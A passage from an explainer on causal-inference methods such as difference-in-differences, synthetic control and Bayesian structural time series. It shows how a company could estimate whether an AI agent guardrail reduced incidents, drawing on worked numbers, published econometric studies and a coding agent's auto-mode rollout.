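If REML fails to converge, which is common in short series, Turner and colleagues suggest ARIMA. The company should choose the method before it sees the results, and publish the estimate of ρ along with the estimated effect. If a second reasonable method puts the p-value on the other side of 0.05, the logged data are not enough to tell whether the guardrail worked.

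Switching from weekly to daily data moves a company down this table, but the extra points add much less information than independent points would. Twenty-four weeks become 168 days, but a long project or attack campaign then affects dozens of neighbouring points instead of a few.

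## How does difference-in-differences use a staged rollout?

When a company gives a guardrail to some deployments before others, the deployments that are still waiting show how incidents change over the same weeks without it. Difference-in-differences subtracts their change from the change in the guarded group. These invented rates are per 10,000 sessions:

| | Before | After | Difference | Ratio |
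|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded deployments | 12 | 6 | −6 | 0.50 |
| Unguarded deployments | 10 | 7 | −3 | 0.70 |

A before-and-after comparison of the guarded deployments gives −6, and a comparison of the two groups after the switch gives −1. Difference-in-differences subtracts the unguarded group's change from the guarded group's change, which gives −6 − (−3) = −3. If the guarded group's rate had changed by the same amount as the unguarded group's, it would have fallen from 12 to 9. It fell to 6, which is 33% lower than 9.

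Analysts usually get the same number from a regression:

rate = a + b × Guarded + c × After + d × (Guarded × After)

Guarded and After each equal 1 or 0. Here a is 10, b is 2 (the guarded group's higher starting rate), c is −3 (the change both groups had) and d is −3 (the guardrail's effect). The regression also gives a standard error.

The estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed alike had there been no guardrail:

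average Y(0) of the guarded group, after minus before = average Y(0) of the unguarded group, after minus before

The groups can start at different levels, as they do here. The logs contain three of these four averages. The fourth is the rate the guarded deployments would have had after the switch without the guardrail. We can't observe it, so no amount of data can confirm the assumption. The assumption fails, for instance, if the company guarded the deployments that had just had a bad month.

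### Points or percentages?

The estimate from the same four numbers changes if we assume that, without the guardrail, both groups' rates would have changed by the same percentage. The unguarded rate fell to 0.70 of its old value, so the guarded rate would have fallen to 12 × 0.70 = 8.4. The observed rate of 6 is 0.71 times that, so the estimated reduction is 29% instead of 33%.

That gap hardly matters, but the choice of scale can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the company guards its riskiest deployments first. Their rate falls from 20 to 13, while the rate elsewhere falls from 10 to 5:

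| Without the guardrail, the guarded group would have had | Expected rate | Observed rate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fall in points | 15 | 13 | 13% fewer incidents |
| The same fall in per cent | 10 | 13 | 30% more incidents |

*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if treatment is as good as random, outcomes in each group would be stable over time without treatment, or the population is a mixture of people who fit the first condition and people who fit the second. A single session either has an incident or does not, so recoding that outcome changes nothing. The conflict between scales arises when the analyst turns sessions into rates and compares logarithms or ratios.

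Outside those situations, Roth and Sant'Anna advise researchers to justify their choice of scale using what they know about the setting. If a new model avoids 30% of the mistakes its predecessor made, percentages are the natural choice. If the company repaired a faulty tool that had been causing 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions everywhere, points make more sense. The choice matters less when the two groups start with similar rates.

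The data can sometimes rule out parallel trends on a particular scale. Roth and Sant'Anna compared American states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not. For 2007 to 2015, parallel trends on every scale would have required a negative number of people earning about $5 to $7 an hour, which is impossible (p < 0.001). They found no such contradiction for 2010 to 2015. The check is simpler for incident rates. If the rate in unguarded deployments falls by 3 per 10,000, a guarded deployment that started at 2 per 10,000 could not have had the same absolute fall without the guardrail, because its rate would have dropped below zero.

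### Several start dates

Most staged rollouts have more than two groups and more than one start date. The usual analysis is a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives every deployment and every period its own intercept:

rate = deployment intercept + period intercept + β × Guarded

Guarded is 1 in periods when a deployment has the guardrail and 0 otherwise. This regression can give a badly wrong estimate if the effect changes over time. In the invented example below, every deployment would have had 10 incidents per 10,000 sessions each month without the guardrail. The guardrail prevents 2 of these in its first month and 6 in its second, after the company has tuned the rules.

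| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group (guardrail from month 2) | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Late group (guardrail from month 3) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The guardrail always helps, but the regression gives β = 0. With two groups of equal size, β is the average of two comparisons:

- From month 1 to month 2, the early group changes by −2 and the late group by 0, so the difference is −2.
- From month 2 to month 3, the late group changes by −2 and the early group by −4, so the difference is +2.

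The second comparison uses the early group as a control even though that group already has the guardrail. The regression therefore counts the early group's continuing improvement as a change that would have happened to both groups anyway, and subtracts it from the late group's result. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021) that the regression always averages two-group comparisons like these, including ones that use already treated units as controls. Those comparisons don't bias the estimate if the effect is the same in every month. For example, a guardrail that prevented exactly 2 incidents every month from its first day would give β = −2.

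Adding deployments that never get the guardrail reduces the error but does not remove it. If a third group of the same size never gets the guardrail and stays at 10, β is −2, while the average effect over the three guarded group-months is −3.3.

### Two estimators that avoid the problem

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, calculate a separate effect for each starting group in each period. The comparison units can be those that have not yet received the treatment:

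effect = change in the group since its last untreated period − change in the not-yet-treated units over the same time

With the third group as the comparison, the early group's effect is (8 − 10) − 0 = −2 in month 2 and (4 − 10) − 0 = −6 in month 3. The late group's effect is −2 in month 3. The analyst then averages these effects in a way that suits the question.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) uses imputation, which means filling in missing values. The analyst fits the deployment and period intercepts using only observations without the guardrail, then uses them to predict what each guarded deployment's rate would have been without it. The estimated effect is the average of the actual rate minus the predicted rate. Here every prediction is 10, so the estimate is again −3.3.

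The two methods can disagree because they use different baselines. As Callaway explains in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022), the Callaway and Sant'Anna prediction starts from the outcome in a single base period. Imputation uses all the earlier periods. Suppose a deployment had weekly rates of 10, 10, 10 and 14 incidents per 10,000 before it got a guardrail that has no effect, and 10 afterwards, while unguarded deployments stayed at 10. With the last week as the base, the guardrail seems to prevent 4 incidents per 10,000. With imputation, the baseline is the four-week average of 11, and the guardrail seems to prevent 1. Imputation is therefore less distorted when someone switches on a guardrail after a bad week, but it depends more on the trends having been parallel throughout the earlier period.

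Neither method can estimate anything once every deployment has the guardrail. Without the third group, month 3 would have no unguarded deployments, and neither method could estimate the early group's −6. To estimate the effect after three months, a company has to leave some deployments unguarded for that long.

### What an event-study plot can reveal

An event-study plot shows the estimated effect by time since each deployment's own start date. In the example, the estimate is −2 for the first guarded month and −6 for the second. The second estimate comes only from the early group, because the late group has had the guardrail for just one month. Later points often come from fewer deployments, so the curve may change because the mix of deployments has changed.

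The plot also includes the periods before the start date, when the estimates should be near zero. Analysts often test this and take a non-significant result as support for parallel trends. This is weak evidence, because the test can miss a drift that produces a large false effect.

Suppose the guardrail does nothing, but incidents in the guarded group are already falling by 0.2 per 10,000 a week relative to the unguarded group and continue to do so. The analyst has eight weeks of data from before the guardrail is switched on and eight from after, and the weekly difference between the groups varies independently around this trend with a standard deviation of 1 per 10,000. A test for a straight-line drift in the first eight weeks would fail to detect it at least three times out of four. Because the midpoints of the two periods are eight weeks apart, the guardrail would seem to prevent 8 × 0.2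 = 1.6 incidents per 10,000, and this false effect would usually be statistically significant.

Jonathan Roth showed in *Pretest with Caution* (2022) that the bias from differing trends can get worse if researchers proceed only when a test of the trends before the rollout finds no difference. A group whose rate is drifting down can look flat because chance pushed the rate up in the last few weeks before the rollout. If the analyst then uses the last of those weeks as the baseline, the apparent fall is even larger than the drift alone would produce. Partly for this reason, Borusyak and colleagues recommend testing the assumptions separately from estimating the effect.

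The company can ask how large a violation of parallel trends it would take to change the conclusion. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) reviews several ways of doing this, including one from Ashesh Rambachan and Roth's *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023). In that method, the analyst finds the largest month-to-month shift in the gap between the groups before the treatment, and assumes that later shifts unrelated to the treatment are at most M times as large.

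Suppose the largest earlier shift was 0.5 per 10,000 and the estimated effect is −3 in each of three months. Shifts can add up, so the range widens with time:

| | M = 1 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | −3.5 to −2.5 | −4 to −2 |
| Month 2 | −4 to −2 | −5 to −1 |
| Month 3 | −4.5 to −1.5 | −6 to 0 |

There would still be a fall in month 1 with shifts of almost six times the earlier maximum, but in month 3 only with shifts of less than twice that maximum. Sampling error widens all these ranges. For groups that were drifting apart steadily, Rambachan and Roth offer another version that limits how sharply the drift can change direction.

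### Why each unit needs its own start date

Researchers used these methods in 2026 to study what happens when programmers adopt coding agents and similar AI tools. None of the four studies below estimates the effect of a guardrail on incidents, but the researchers faced many of the problems that a company would face with its own rollout.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The data covered 802 developers over 28 months. The main analysis used the 564 with at least three active months, of whom 451 adopted the AI tools and 113 never did.

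The announcement reached everyone on the same day, which left no comparison group. Its date was also a poor guide to when each developer's work changed, because some had started using AI months earlier and others started months later. He et al. illustrate the problem with simulated developers whose output jumps when they adopt AI. The jumps blur into a gradual rise when the analyst lines developers up by the announcement date, but they are obvious when the analyst uses each developer's first month with AI instead.

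The size of the effect depended on the method:

| Method | Estimated rise in monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| Regression with one term for all months after the announcement | 42% |
| Regression with an intercept for each month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 18% (not significant) |
| Imputation | 14% (p < 0.10) |

Removing the already guarded controls made the estimated effect larger in the three-month guardrail example, but the same correction made it smaller here. He and colleagues think the comparison group is the likely reason. Almost everyone had adopted AI by early 2026, so the estimates for those months rely on the few developers who had not, whose output was also rising. Some of them may also have been using AI. Of the 113 supposed non-adopters, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Counting these 36 as adopters and correcting other start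 dates raised the first estimate in the table from 42% to 51%.

He and colleagues found no significant differences before adoption in their event study, which supports parallel trends as far as such a test can. The test cannot rule out that developers started using AI in the same month they decided to work harder. To check this, they looked at working days and found that extra days explained at most about a third of the initial jump.

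A guardrail study would likewise measure time from the day each customer's deployment received the guardrail, not from the day of the press release. The start date must not depend on the outcome. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, had no usage records for the open-source projects they studied, so they dated adoption from each project's first pull request by an agent. Among projects new to AI tools, they found about 111% more commits (saved code changes) in the adoption month. Some of this spike may be an artefact, because a month could only count as the adoption month if somebody submitted agent-written code in it. A company would make a similar mistake if it dated each customer's guardrail from the first action it blocked, which tends to come in a week of risky activity.

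### Results from code repositories

Agarwal and colleagues matched 401 projects that had no earlier AI editor to 606 similar projects, and 117 projects that already used one to 73 others. Using imputation, they estimated these average changes after agents arrived:

| | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
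| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The complexity result is open to doubt because, in projects with an earlier AI editor, complexity was already significantly higher two months before the recorded adoption date. These projects may have adopted agents earlier than the records show, or they may have been changing for another reason. Agarwal and colleagues say such differences are not widespread enough to indicate a clear violation of parallel trends, but they call them concerning.

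*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the same projects and made a comparison more relevant to guardrails, between projects that contained saved instructions or settings for AI agents and projects that did not. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 27% with such files and by 53% without them. Teams that write rules for agents are probably more careful in other ways, so the difference is not an estimate of the rules' effect. The paper describes the result as hypothesis-generating.

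Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, show that a sound design can still mislead if the outcome is a ratio. They compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agents with 77 that had not. Structural flaws per thousand lines of code fell by 6.7% (p = 0.004), and the trends before adoption were flat (p = 0.90). But the number of flaws hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82). The ratio fell because the projects had 12.8% more code. Incidents per action can mislead in the same way if the number of actions changes.

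### Auto mode as a staged rollout

Anthropic's flagged-session comparison could not separate the effect of auto mode from the habits of the people who chose it. The later change of default offers a better comparison, because Anthropic set the dates by subscription plan and provider. An analyst with access to the session logs could use this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Customers affected |
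|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Auto mode opens on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry; default model changes on AWS and Vertex AI | Part of the comparison group |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces the new default and stops charging for the classifier's extra tokens | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team |
| 14 August | New sessions start in auto mode | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team |
| Between 29 August and 28 September | Version 2.1.283 makes auto mode the default for terminal and VS Code sessions | All other plans and providers, with a few exceptions |

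Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed on 14 August that the new default was live. Anthropic kept auto mode opt-in for Enterprise customers, API users and customers of cloud providers, and said it planned to switch them "in the coming month". Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation ties that switch to version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. The latest version in Anthropic's *Changelog* on 29 August was 2.1.251. On 28 September, Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Code Modes Compared*, described 2.1.283 as already released. The clean comparison therefore lasted at least two weeks and at most six and a half.

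The analyst could compare Team organisations with Enterprise organisations of similar size that do similar work. The outcome would be the weekly share of sessions with a completed unsafe action, as labelled by a single detector that stays unchanged throughout the study. Individual Pro users are a poorer match for Enterprise, because hobby projects and summer holidays could change their sessions in August without much effect on sessions at large companies.

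Cloud customers are also a doubtful comparison group. *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists both July changes in the table, so some of these customers received a new default model and access to auto mode five weeks before the main switch. The analyst could leave them out or start the series after 10 July, which would leave only four weeks of data before the announcement.

The announcement gave users a week's notice, and auto mode became cheaper the same day, so some users probably switched early. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that the standard notation rules out such anticipation, meaning that outcomes cannot depend on future treatment. The baseline should therefore end on 6 August, and the plot should show 7 to 13 August as a separate period.

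Claude Code releases often contain dozens of other changes, which matter here only if they affected the two groups differently. The guardrail also changed when Anthropic began moving the classifier's checks onto its servers. This started with version 2.1.271 for interactive terminal sessions on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and with version 2.1.278 for those on Enterprise plans and the API. The comparison may therefore measure a different version of auto mode in its last weeks than in its first.

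After version 2.1.283, most of the comparison group is gone. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode, so they could serve as a group that never received the default. But they can choose auto mode, and firms that handle medical records may have unusual tasks. Researchers could also repeat the study with a second rollout. In late October, Anthropic started to make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, with Enterprise to follow later.

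Customers on the same plan all got the default on the same date, so the analyst should cluster standard errors by plan. This leaves only a handful of clusters, however many sessions there are.

### Scaling by uptake

Under a new default, some sessions in the group that receives it still run in other modes, and some in the comparison group use auto mode. Anthropic had already offered auto mode as an opt-in, first to Team users and then to Enterprise and API users, as announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Some Enterprise customers had made it their default, including Garner Health, which did so for all 550 employees. When the default changed, Team administrators who had fixed a default kept it, and users with their own default could decline a one-time invitation to switch. Older versions of Claude Code still started in manual mode and, because of a bug, so did the first session on some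 new installations before version 2.1.251.

It would be a mistake to drop the people who refused auto mode or switched back. They may be the most careful users, or the ones with the riskiest work, and removing them from only one group would destroy the comparison. The analyst should keep everyone in the group their plan put them in, estimate the effect of the new default, and then adjust for how many sessions it moved. With invented numbers:

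| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in auto mode, plans with the new default | 30% | 75% | +45 points |
| Sessions in auto mode, comparison plans | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Incidents per 10,000, plans with the new default | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Incidents per 10,000, comparison plans | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The new default lowered incidents by 2 per 10,000 sessions and raised the use of auto mode by 40 percentage points. If it affected incidents only by moving sessions into auto mode, then

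effect of auto mode = −2 ÷ 0.40 = −5 per 10,000 sessions

The −2 measures how changing the default affected all sessions on those plans taken together. The −5 applies to the sessions that the new default moved into auto mode. It is weak evidence about people who had chosen auto mode months before, or those who refused it.

Scaling also assumes that the effect of auto mode didn't change for the people who were already using it. Suppose Anthropic improved the classifier in mid-August. Sessions already in auto mode would then have fewer incidents, and the plans with the new default had more of these sessions to begin with (30% against 20%). The calculation would wrongly attribute the extra improvement on those plans to the sessions that had just switched.

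Dividing by uptake also magnifies any error in the first estimate. If the 95% confidence interval for the −2 runs from −4 to 0, the interval for the −5 runs from −10 to 0, even if the company knows the uptake exactly. A departure from parallel trends of 0.5 per 10,000 becomes an error of 1.25 per 10,000. If the default had moved only 5% of sessions, the same departure would become an error of 10 per 10,000, which is more than the entire incident rate.

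## What if only one deployment got the guardrail?

Suppose a company switches on a guardrail for one large customer, and no single other customer's incident rate has followed a similar path. The company can then use synthetic control to compare that customer with a weighted average of customers without the guardrail, known as donors.

### From the Basque Country to California

Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced the method in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* (2003) to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy. The Basque Country had been richer and more industrial than the rest of Spain, so the national average was a poor comparison. Projecting the region's own trend was also unreliable, because all of Spain was in a downturn when the violence peaked. They instead used a blend of 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid, which had almost the same income per person in the 1960s ($5,271, against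 $5,285 in the Basque Country). In the 1980s and 1990s, income per person was about 10% lower in the Basque Country than in the blend.

The best-known application is to California's Proposition 99, which from January 1989 raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Average yearly sales fell from 116.0 packs per person in 1970–1988 to 60.4 in 1989–2000, according to Mendez, in *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*. But smoking was declining in other states too. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, compared California with this blend:

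| State | Weight |
|---|---|
| Utah | 0.334 |
| Nevada | 0.234 |
| Montana | 0.199 |
| Colorado | 0.164 |
| Connecticut | 0.069 |
| 33 other states | 0 |

In 1988, sales were 90.1 packs per person in California, 91.6 in the blend and 114.2 in the average donor state. After that, California's sales fell further and further below the blend's. The gap reached 26 packs in 2000 and averaged almost 20 over the twelve years, a reduction of about 25%. The before-and-after fall of 55.6 packs is almost three times the average gap.

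### How the weights are chosen

In the simplest version, the analyst chooses the weights w that minimise

sum over the earlier weeks of (guarded deployment's rate − weighted sum of the donors' rates)²

The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The method can also match other characteristics. Abadie and colleagues matched cigarette prices, income, the share of young people, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in three earlier years.

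Here is an invented example, in incidents per 10,000 sessions:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | After the switch | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded deployment | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | |
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Donor B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Donor C | 12 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Blend | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | |

Half of A plus half of B matches the guarded deployment exactly in all three weeks before the switch. After the switch, the blend is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10 and the guarded deployment is 7, so the estimated effect is −3. A before-and-after comparison would give zero, because the guarded deployment also averaged 7 before the switch. Difference-in-differences with all three donors weighted equally would give −0.7.

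Matching the past helps if the same causes drive incidents everywhere but affect some deployments more than others. Abadie and colleagues describe this with a factor model, which in its simplest form is

rate without the guardrail = shared level that week + strength of the cause that week × deployment's sensitivity to it + noise

The cause might be a wave of malicious web pages, which affects agents more if they browse a lot. Difference-in-differences removes this effect only if the wave's strength stays constant or both groups are equally sensitive to it. A blend of unguarded deployments that follows the guarded one through many rises and falls probably has about the same sensitivity, so it should also respond similarly after the guardrail is turned on. This isn't guaranteed for a cause that was absent in the earlier weeks.

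### Which donors does an operator have?

A company that runs agents could use at least four kinds of donor:

| Donors | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers | Often numerous | Few incidents each; different work |
| Other regions | Many sessions each | Few of them; different holidays and working hours |
| Other products | Same company and often the same detector | Different tools, instructions and update dates |
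| Other types of incident in the guarded deployment | Same users, tasks and model | The guardrail may change them too |

Other customers are usually the best donors to start with. The company can group small customers with similar work to reduce noise, but this leaves fewer donors. Regions suit a feature that launches country by country. For example, *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) added New Zealand and India as donors to check a comparison with Australia.

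Other incident types in the same deployment need the most care as donors, because the guardrail can affect them too. For example, a guardrail that checks only deletions can also reduce wrongly sent messages, since an agent that stops after a blocked deletion sends fewer messages. Different types of incident also occur at very different rates, so the analyst should first divide each series by its average from before the guardrail.

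Donors must not have adopted similar measures. Abadie and colleagues dropped four states that started their own tobacco programmes and seven that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more. A company should likewise drop customers who introduced their own guardrail during the study.

The guardrail can also affect the donors indirectly, as the Connecticut crackdown may have affected neighbouring states. Abadie and colleagues considered whether anti-smoking sentiment had spread from California to other states. In the three-week example, if shared instructions based on the guardrail's blocks lower A and B by 2 each, the blend falls from 10 to 8 and the estimate shrinks from −3 to −1. If frustrated users instead take their risky tasks to unguarded deployments, which raises A and B by 2 each, the estimate grows to −5.

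### Ranking the result against placebos

The company also needs to know how large a gap the method produces where there was no guardrail. In permutation inference, the analyst pretends that each donor in turn received the guardrail, builds a synthetic control for it from the other units, and records the gap after the switch. The p-value is the share of all units, including the guarded one, with a gap at least as large as the guarded deployment's. With 19 donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If one donor has a larger gap, the p-value is 0.10.

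Some donors will have large gaps because no blend resembles them. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any donor state in every year before 1989, so no average of other states could match it. Its mean squared gap in those years was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. Abadie and colleagues therefore divided each state's mean squared gap after 1988 by its mean squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states, which gives p = 1/39, or 0.026.

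With 12 donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or 0.077, so even a perfect guardrail could not produce a significant result at the 5% level. One remedy is to add false start dates to the comparison, as *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) does when there are few donors. But neighbouring dates share most of their data, so ten false dates add much less information than ten more donors would. In *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, Lei and Sudijono (2024) instead leave out two units at a time, which gives roughly N² comparisons for N units instead of N. They tested this on samples of 30 states with a threshold of 0.02, at which the ordinary test can never find an effect. Their test found large effects and kept false positives below 2%.

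Permutation inference assumes that every unit was equally likely to receive the measure. Lei and Sudijono calculated that a unit's chance could differ from an equal chance by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction before the California result lost its significance at the 5% level. If a company deliberately chose its riskiest deployment, the difference would easily be larger than that.

The units also need to be similarly noisy. Suppose the true rate is 10 incidents per 10,000 sessions everywhere. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is then about 3.2 per 10,000 for a donor with 10,000 sessions a week, and 1.0 for a guarded deployment with 100,000. The donors' gaps will often be larger than 3 by chance, so a real effect of −3 may not stand out. If the guarded deployment is the small one, its noise can look like an effect. Dividing each unit's gap by its earlier gap reduces this problem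 if the earlier gap measures the noise accurately.

### Matching on luck

A small gap between the guarded deployment and its synthetic control before launch often doesn't mean the gap would have stayed small without the guardrail, because the weights were chosen to make the earlier gap small. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026) gives an extreme example with a single earlier period, adapted here to incidents. Suppose the guarded deployment has a true rate of 12 incidents per 10,000 sessions, 30 unguarded deployments (the donors) each have a true rate of 9, and every deployment has 10,000 sessions a week. In any one week, about six donors will have 12 or more incidents by chance. The method can therefore match the guarded deployment perfectly by picking donors that had unusually many incidents that week. The next week those donors return to 9 on average, so a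 useless guardrail seems to have caused 3 incidents on average. If the guarded deployment's true rate were 6, a useless guardrail would seem to prevent 3 for the same reason.

This is regression to the mean, this time in the comparison group. A longer earlier period helps. Over 24 weeks, a donor's average has a standard deviation of only 0.6, so a donor with a true rate of 9 has almost no chance of averaging 12. The blend would then fit badly, and the analyst would see that the donors were unsuitable.

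Many donors make the problem worse. In the three-week example there were as many donors as weeks, and three unrestricted weights could have matched almost any three numbers. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) shows that in such an unrestricted fit, the remaining gaps contain no information about the noise. It proposes using some periods to choose the weights and others to measure the noise. A company with 24 earlier weeks could fit the weights on the first 16 and measure the gaps in the last 8.

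The analyst can also work with the raw sessions. Rodriguez-Deniz and Blei (2026), in *Exponential Family Synthetic Controls*, model all the observations in each unit and period instead of their average, so a week with 50,000 sessions counts for more than one with 500. Their method can also estimate changes across several categories, such as minor, serious and critical incidents. But it assumes that observations within the same unit and period are independent, and incidents with a shared cause violate that assumption.

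### A deployment unlike all the donors

Companies often guard their riskiest deployment first, and it may have a higher incident rate than any donor. Suppose its rate is 12, 16 and 20 before the switch and 22 afterwards, and the guardrail has no effect. With the same three donors as before, the closest blend is donor A alone, which is far too low. This table compares four ways of predicting the rate after the switch:

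| Method | Predicted rate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard synthetic control (A alone) | 14 | +8 |
| A plus the average earlier gap of 6 | 20 | +2 |
| Weights of 2 on A and −1 on B | 22 | 0 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences, without its penalty | 22 | 0 |

The second row is a demeaned synthetic control, which matches the guarded deployment's movements over time rather than its level. *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit* (Ferman and Pinto, 2019) shows that this can greatly improve on difference-in-differences. It also shows that when the fit is imperfect, bias generally remains if hidden causes influenced which unit was treated, however long the pre-treatment period is.

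Augmented synthetic control moves towards the third row. Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2018), in *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method*, start from the standard blend and correct it with a second model, which predicts later rates from earlier ones:

predicted rate = blend's rate + (model's prediction for the guarded deployment − model's prediction for the blend)

Using ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, is equivalent here to allowing some negative weights, and the penalty limits how far the prediction goes beyond the donors' range. Going beyond that range can increase random error. If the donors are equally noisy, a prediction with weights of 2 and −1 has about three times the random error of one with two weights of 0.5. Going beyond the range also assumes that the relationship between the donors continues to hold at rates no donor has ever had.

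Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, weight the weeks as well as the donors. The analyst first finds donor weights that make the blend run parallel to the guarded deployment, with a constant gap of any size. A penalty spreads these weights over more donors. The analyst then weights the earlier weeks to predict the donors' later rates as closely as possible, again allowing a constant gap. Finally, the analyst runs an ordinary difference-in-differences with both sets of weights. In the example, all the weight falls on donor A and week 3, so the estimate is (22 − 20) − (14 − 12) = 0. This is partly luck, because the guarded deployment had risen twice as fast as A in the earlier weeks and happened to rise at the same rate as A after the switch.

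The choice of method matters in real data too. Arkhangelsky and colleagues applied three methods to the California data:

| Method | Effect on packs per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

They argue that the last estimate is often the most credible when the methods disagree, but its 95% interval, about −28 to +1.5, includes zero. In their simulations, which were based on wage data and had a single treated state, the typical error was 0.069 for synthetic difference-in-differences, 0.074 for synthetic control and 0.138 for difference-in-differences.

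A company also needs enough data for the newer methods' intervals to be useful. *Small Samples and Short Panels* (Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods with as few as six donors and six periods. With one treated unit, synthetic difference-in-differences needed at least 25 donors for its 95% intervals to be reliable. With ten or fewer, they contained the true effect only about 85 to 90% of the time. Augmented synthetic control needed at least 20 periods in total, before and after the change. With six periods, its intervals always contained the true effect, but only because they were too wide to exclude anything. Augmented synthetic control is therefore the better choice for a company with 12 donors and 24 weeks of data.

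Stewart and colleagues also found that the standard software for synthetic difference-in-differences gave standard errors that were far too small until they corrected a setting. When parallel trends held, both newer methods were less precise than plain difference-in-differences, usually with variance up to 1.5 times as large. The simulations in *Assessing Bias and Precision in State Policy Evaluations* (Griswold, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) suggest that augmented synthetic control has less bias but more variance than the other methods when the effect fades. No method did best in every situation they tested.

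### Bayesian structural time series

Bayesian structural time series combines the projection of an interrupted time series with information from donors. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen et al., 2015) models the treated series as a level that can drift over time plus a regression on the donor series. The analyst fits the model to the weeks before the switch and simulates thousands of possible paths for the weeks after it. Each path uses a different plausible set of donors and coefficients, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of donors. Subtracting each path from the observed rates gives one possible series of effects, and the middle 95% of the effects for each week form that week's interval.

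The method also gives a total effect, which a company may care about more than the weekly effects. If the guardrail prevents 3 incidents a week for eight weeks, the total is 24. The analyst adds up the eight weekly effects within each path before calculating the interval, because errors in different weeks are usually correlated. If each weekly estimate has a standard error of 1, the total has a standard error of 2.8 when the errors are independent and 8 when they are identical.

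This approach needs no minimum number of donors for a p-value. But its regression coefficients don't have to be positive or sum to one, and it allows the most extrapolation of the four methods that Pickett and colleagues compared. Its usual version also assumes normally distributed errors, which suits a deployment with hundreds of incidents a week better than one with two.

### Settling the details before the switch

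With so many options, an analyst who has seen the results can usually find a version that gives the preferred answer. Even choices that look harmless can matter. Suppose the company matches deployments on the shares of coding, support and research tasks. The three shares add up to 100%, so analysts normally leave one out. Which one they leave out makes no difference in ordinary regression, but in standard synthetic control it changes how much weight the other variables get. In an example from Pickett and colleagues, another variable received 28%, 46% or 25% of the total weight depending on which category was left out. The default settings for these weights also differ between the R and Stata versions of the most popular package.

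The version with the closest earlier fit may be the one that has matched the most noise, so choosing it doesn't solve the problem. Pickett and colleagues criticise studies that dropped earlier years to improve the fit. They argue that if the blend can't follow the treated unit in those years, the method has failed a placebo test.

Synthetic control lets the company choose the donors, calculate the weights and record both before it switches the guardrail on, because, as Abadie and colleagues point out, the weights depend only on data from before the change. Afterwards, the company should repeat the analysis, leaving out each important donor in turn. In the three-week example, leaving out donor A changes the estimate from −3 to +1.6. A was the only donor whose rate had been rising before the switch, so the whole result depends on whether A was a good guide to what would have happened without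 the guardrail.

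## What if the model was updated at the same time?

On 16 April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released it with a new system prompt instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls. Coding quality fell, and nobody could tell from the date alone whether the model or the instruction was responsible. A company that switches on a guardrail on the day of a model update would have the same difficulty explaining a change in its incident rate.

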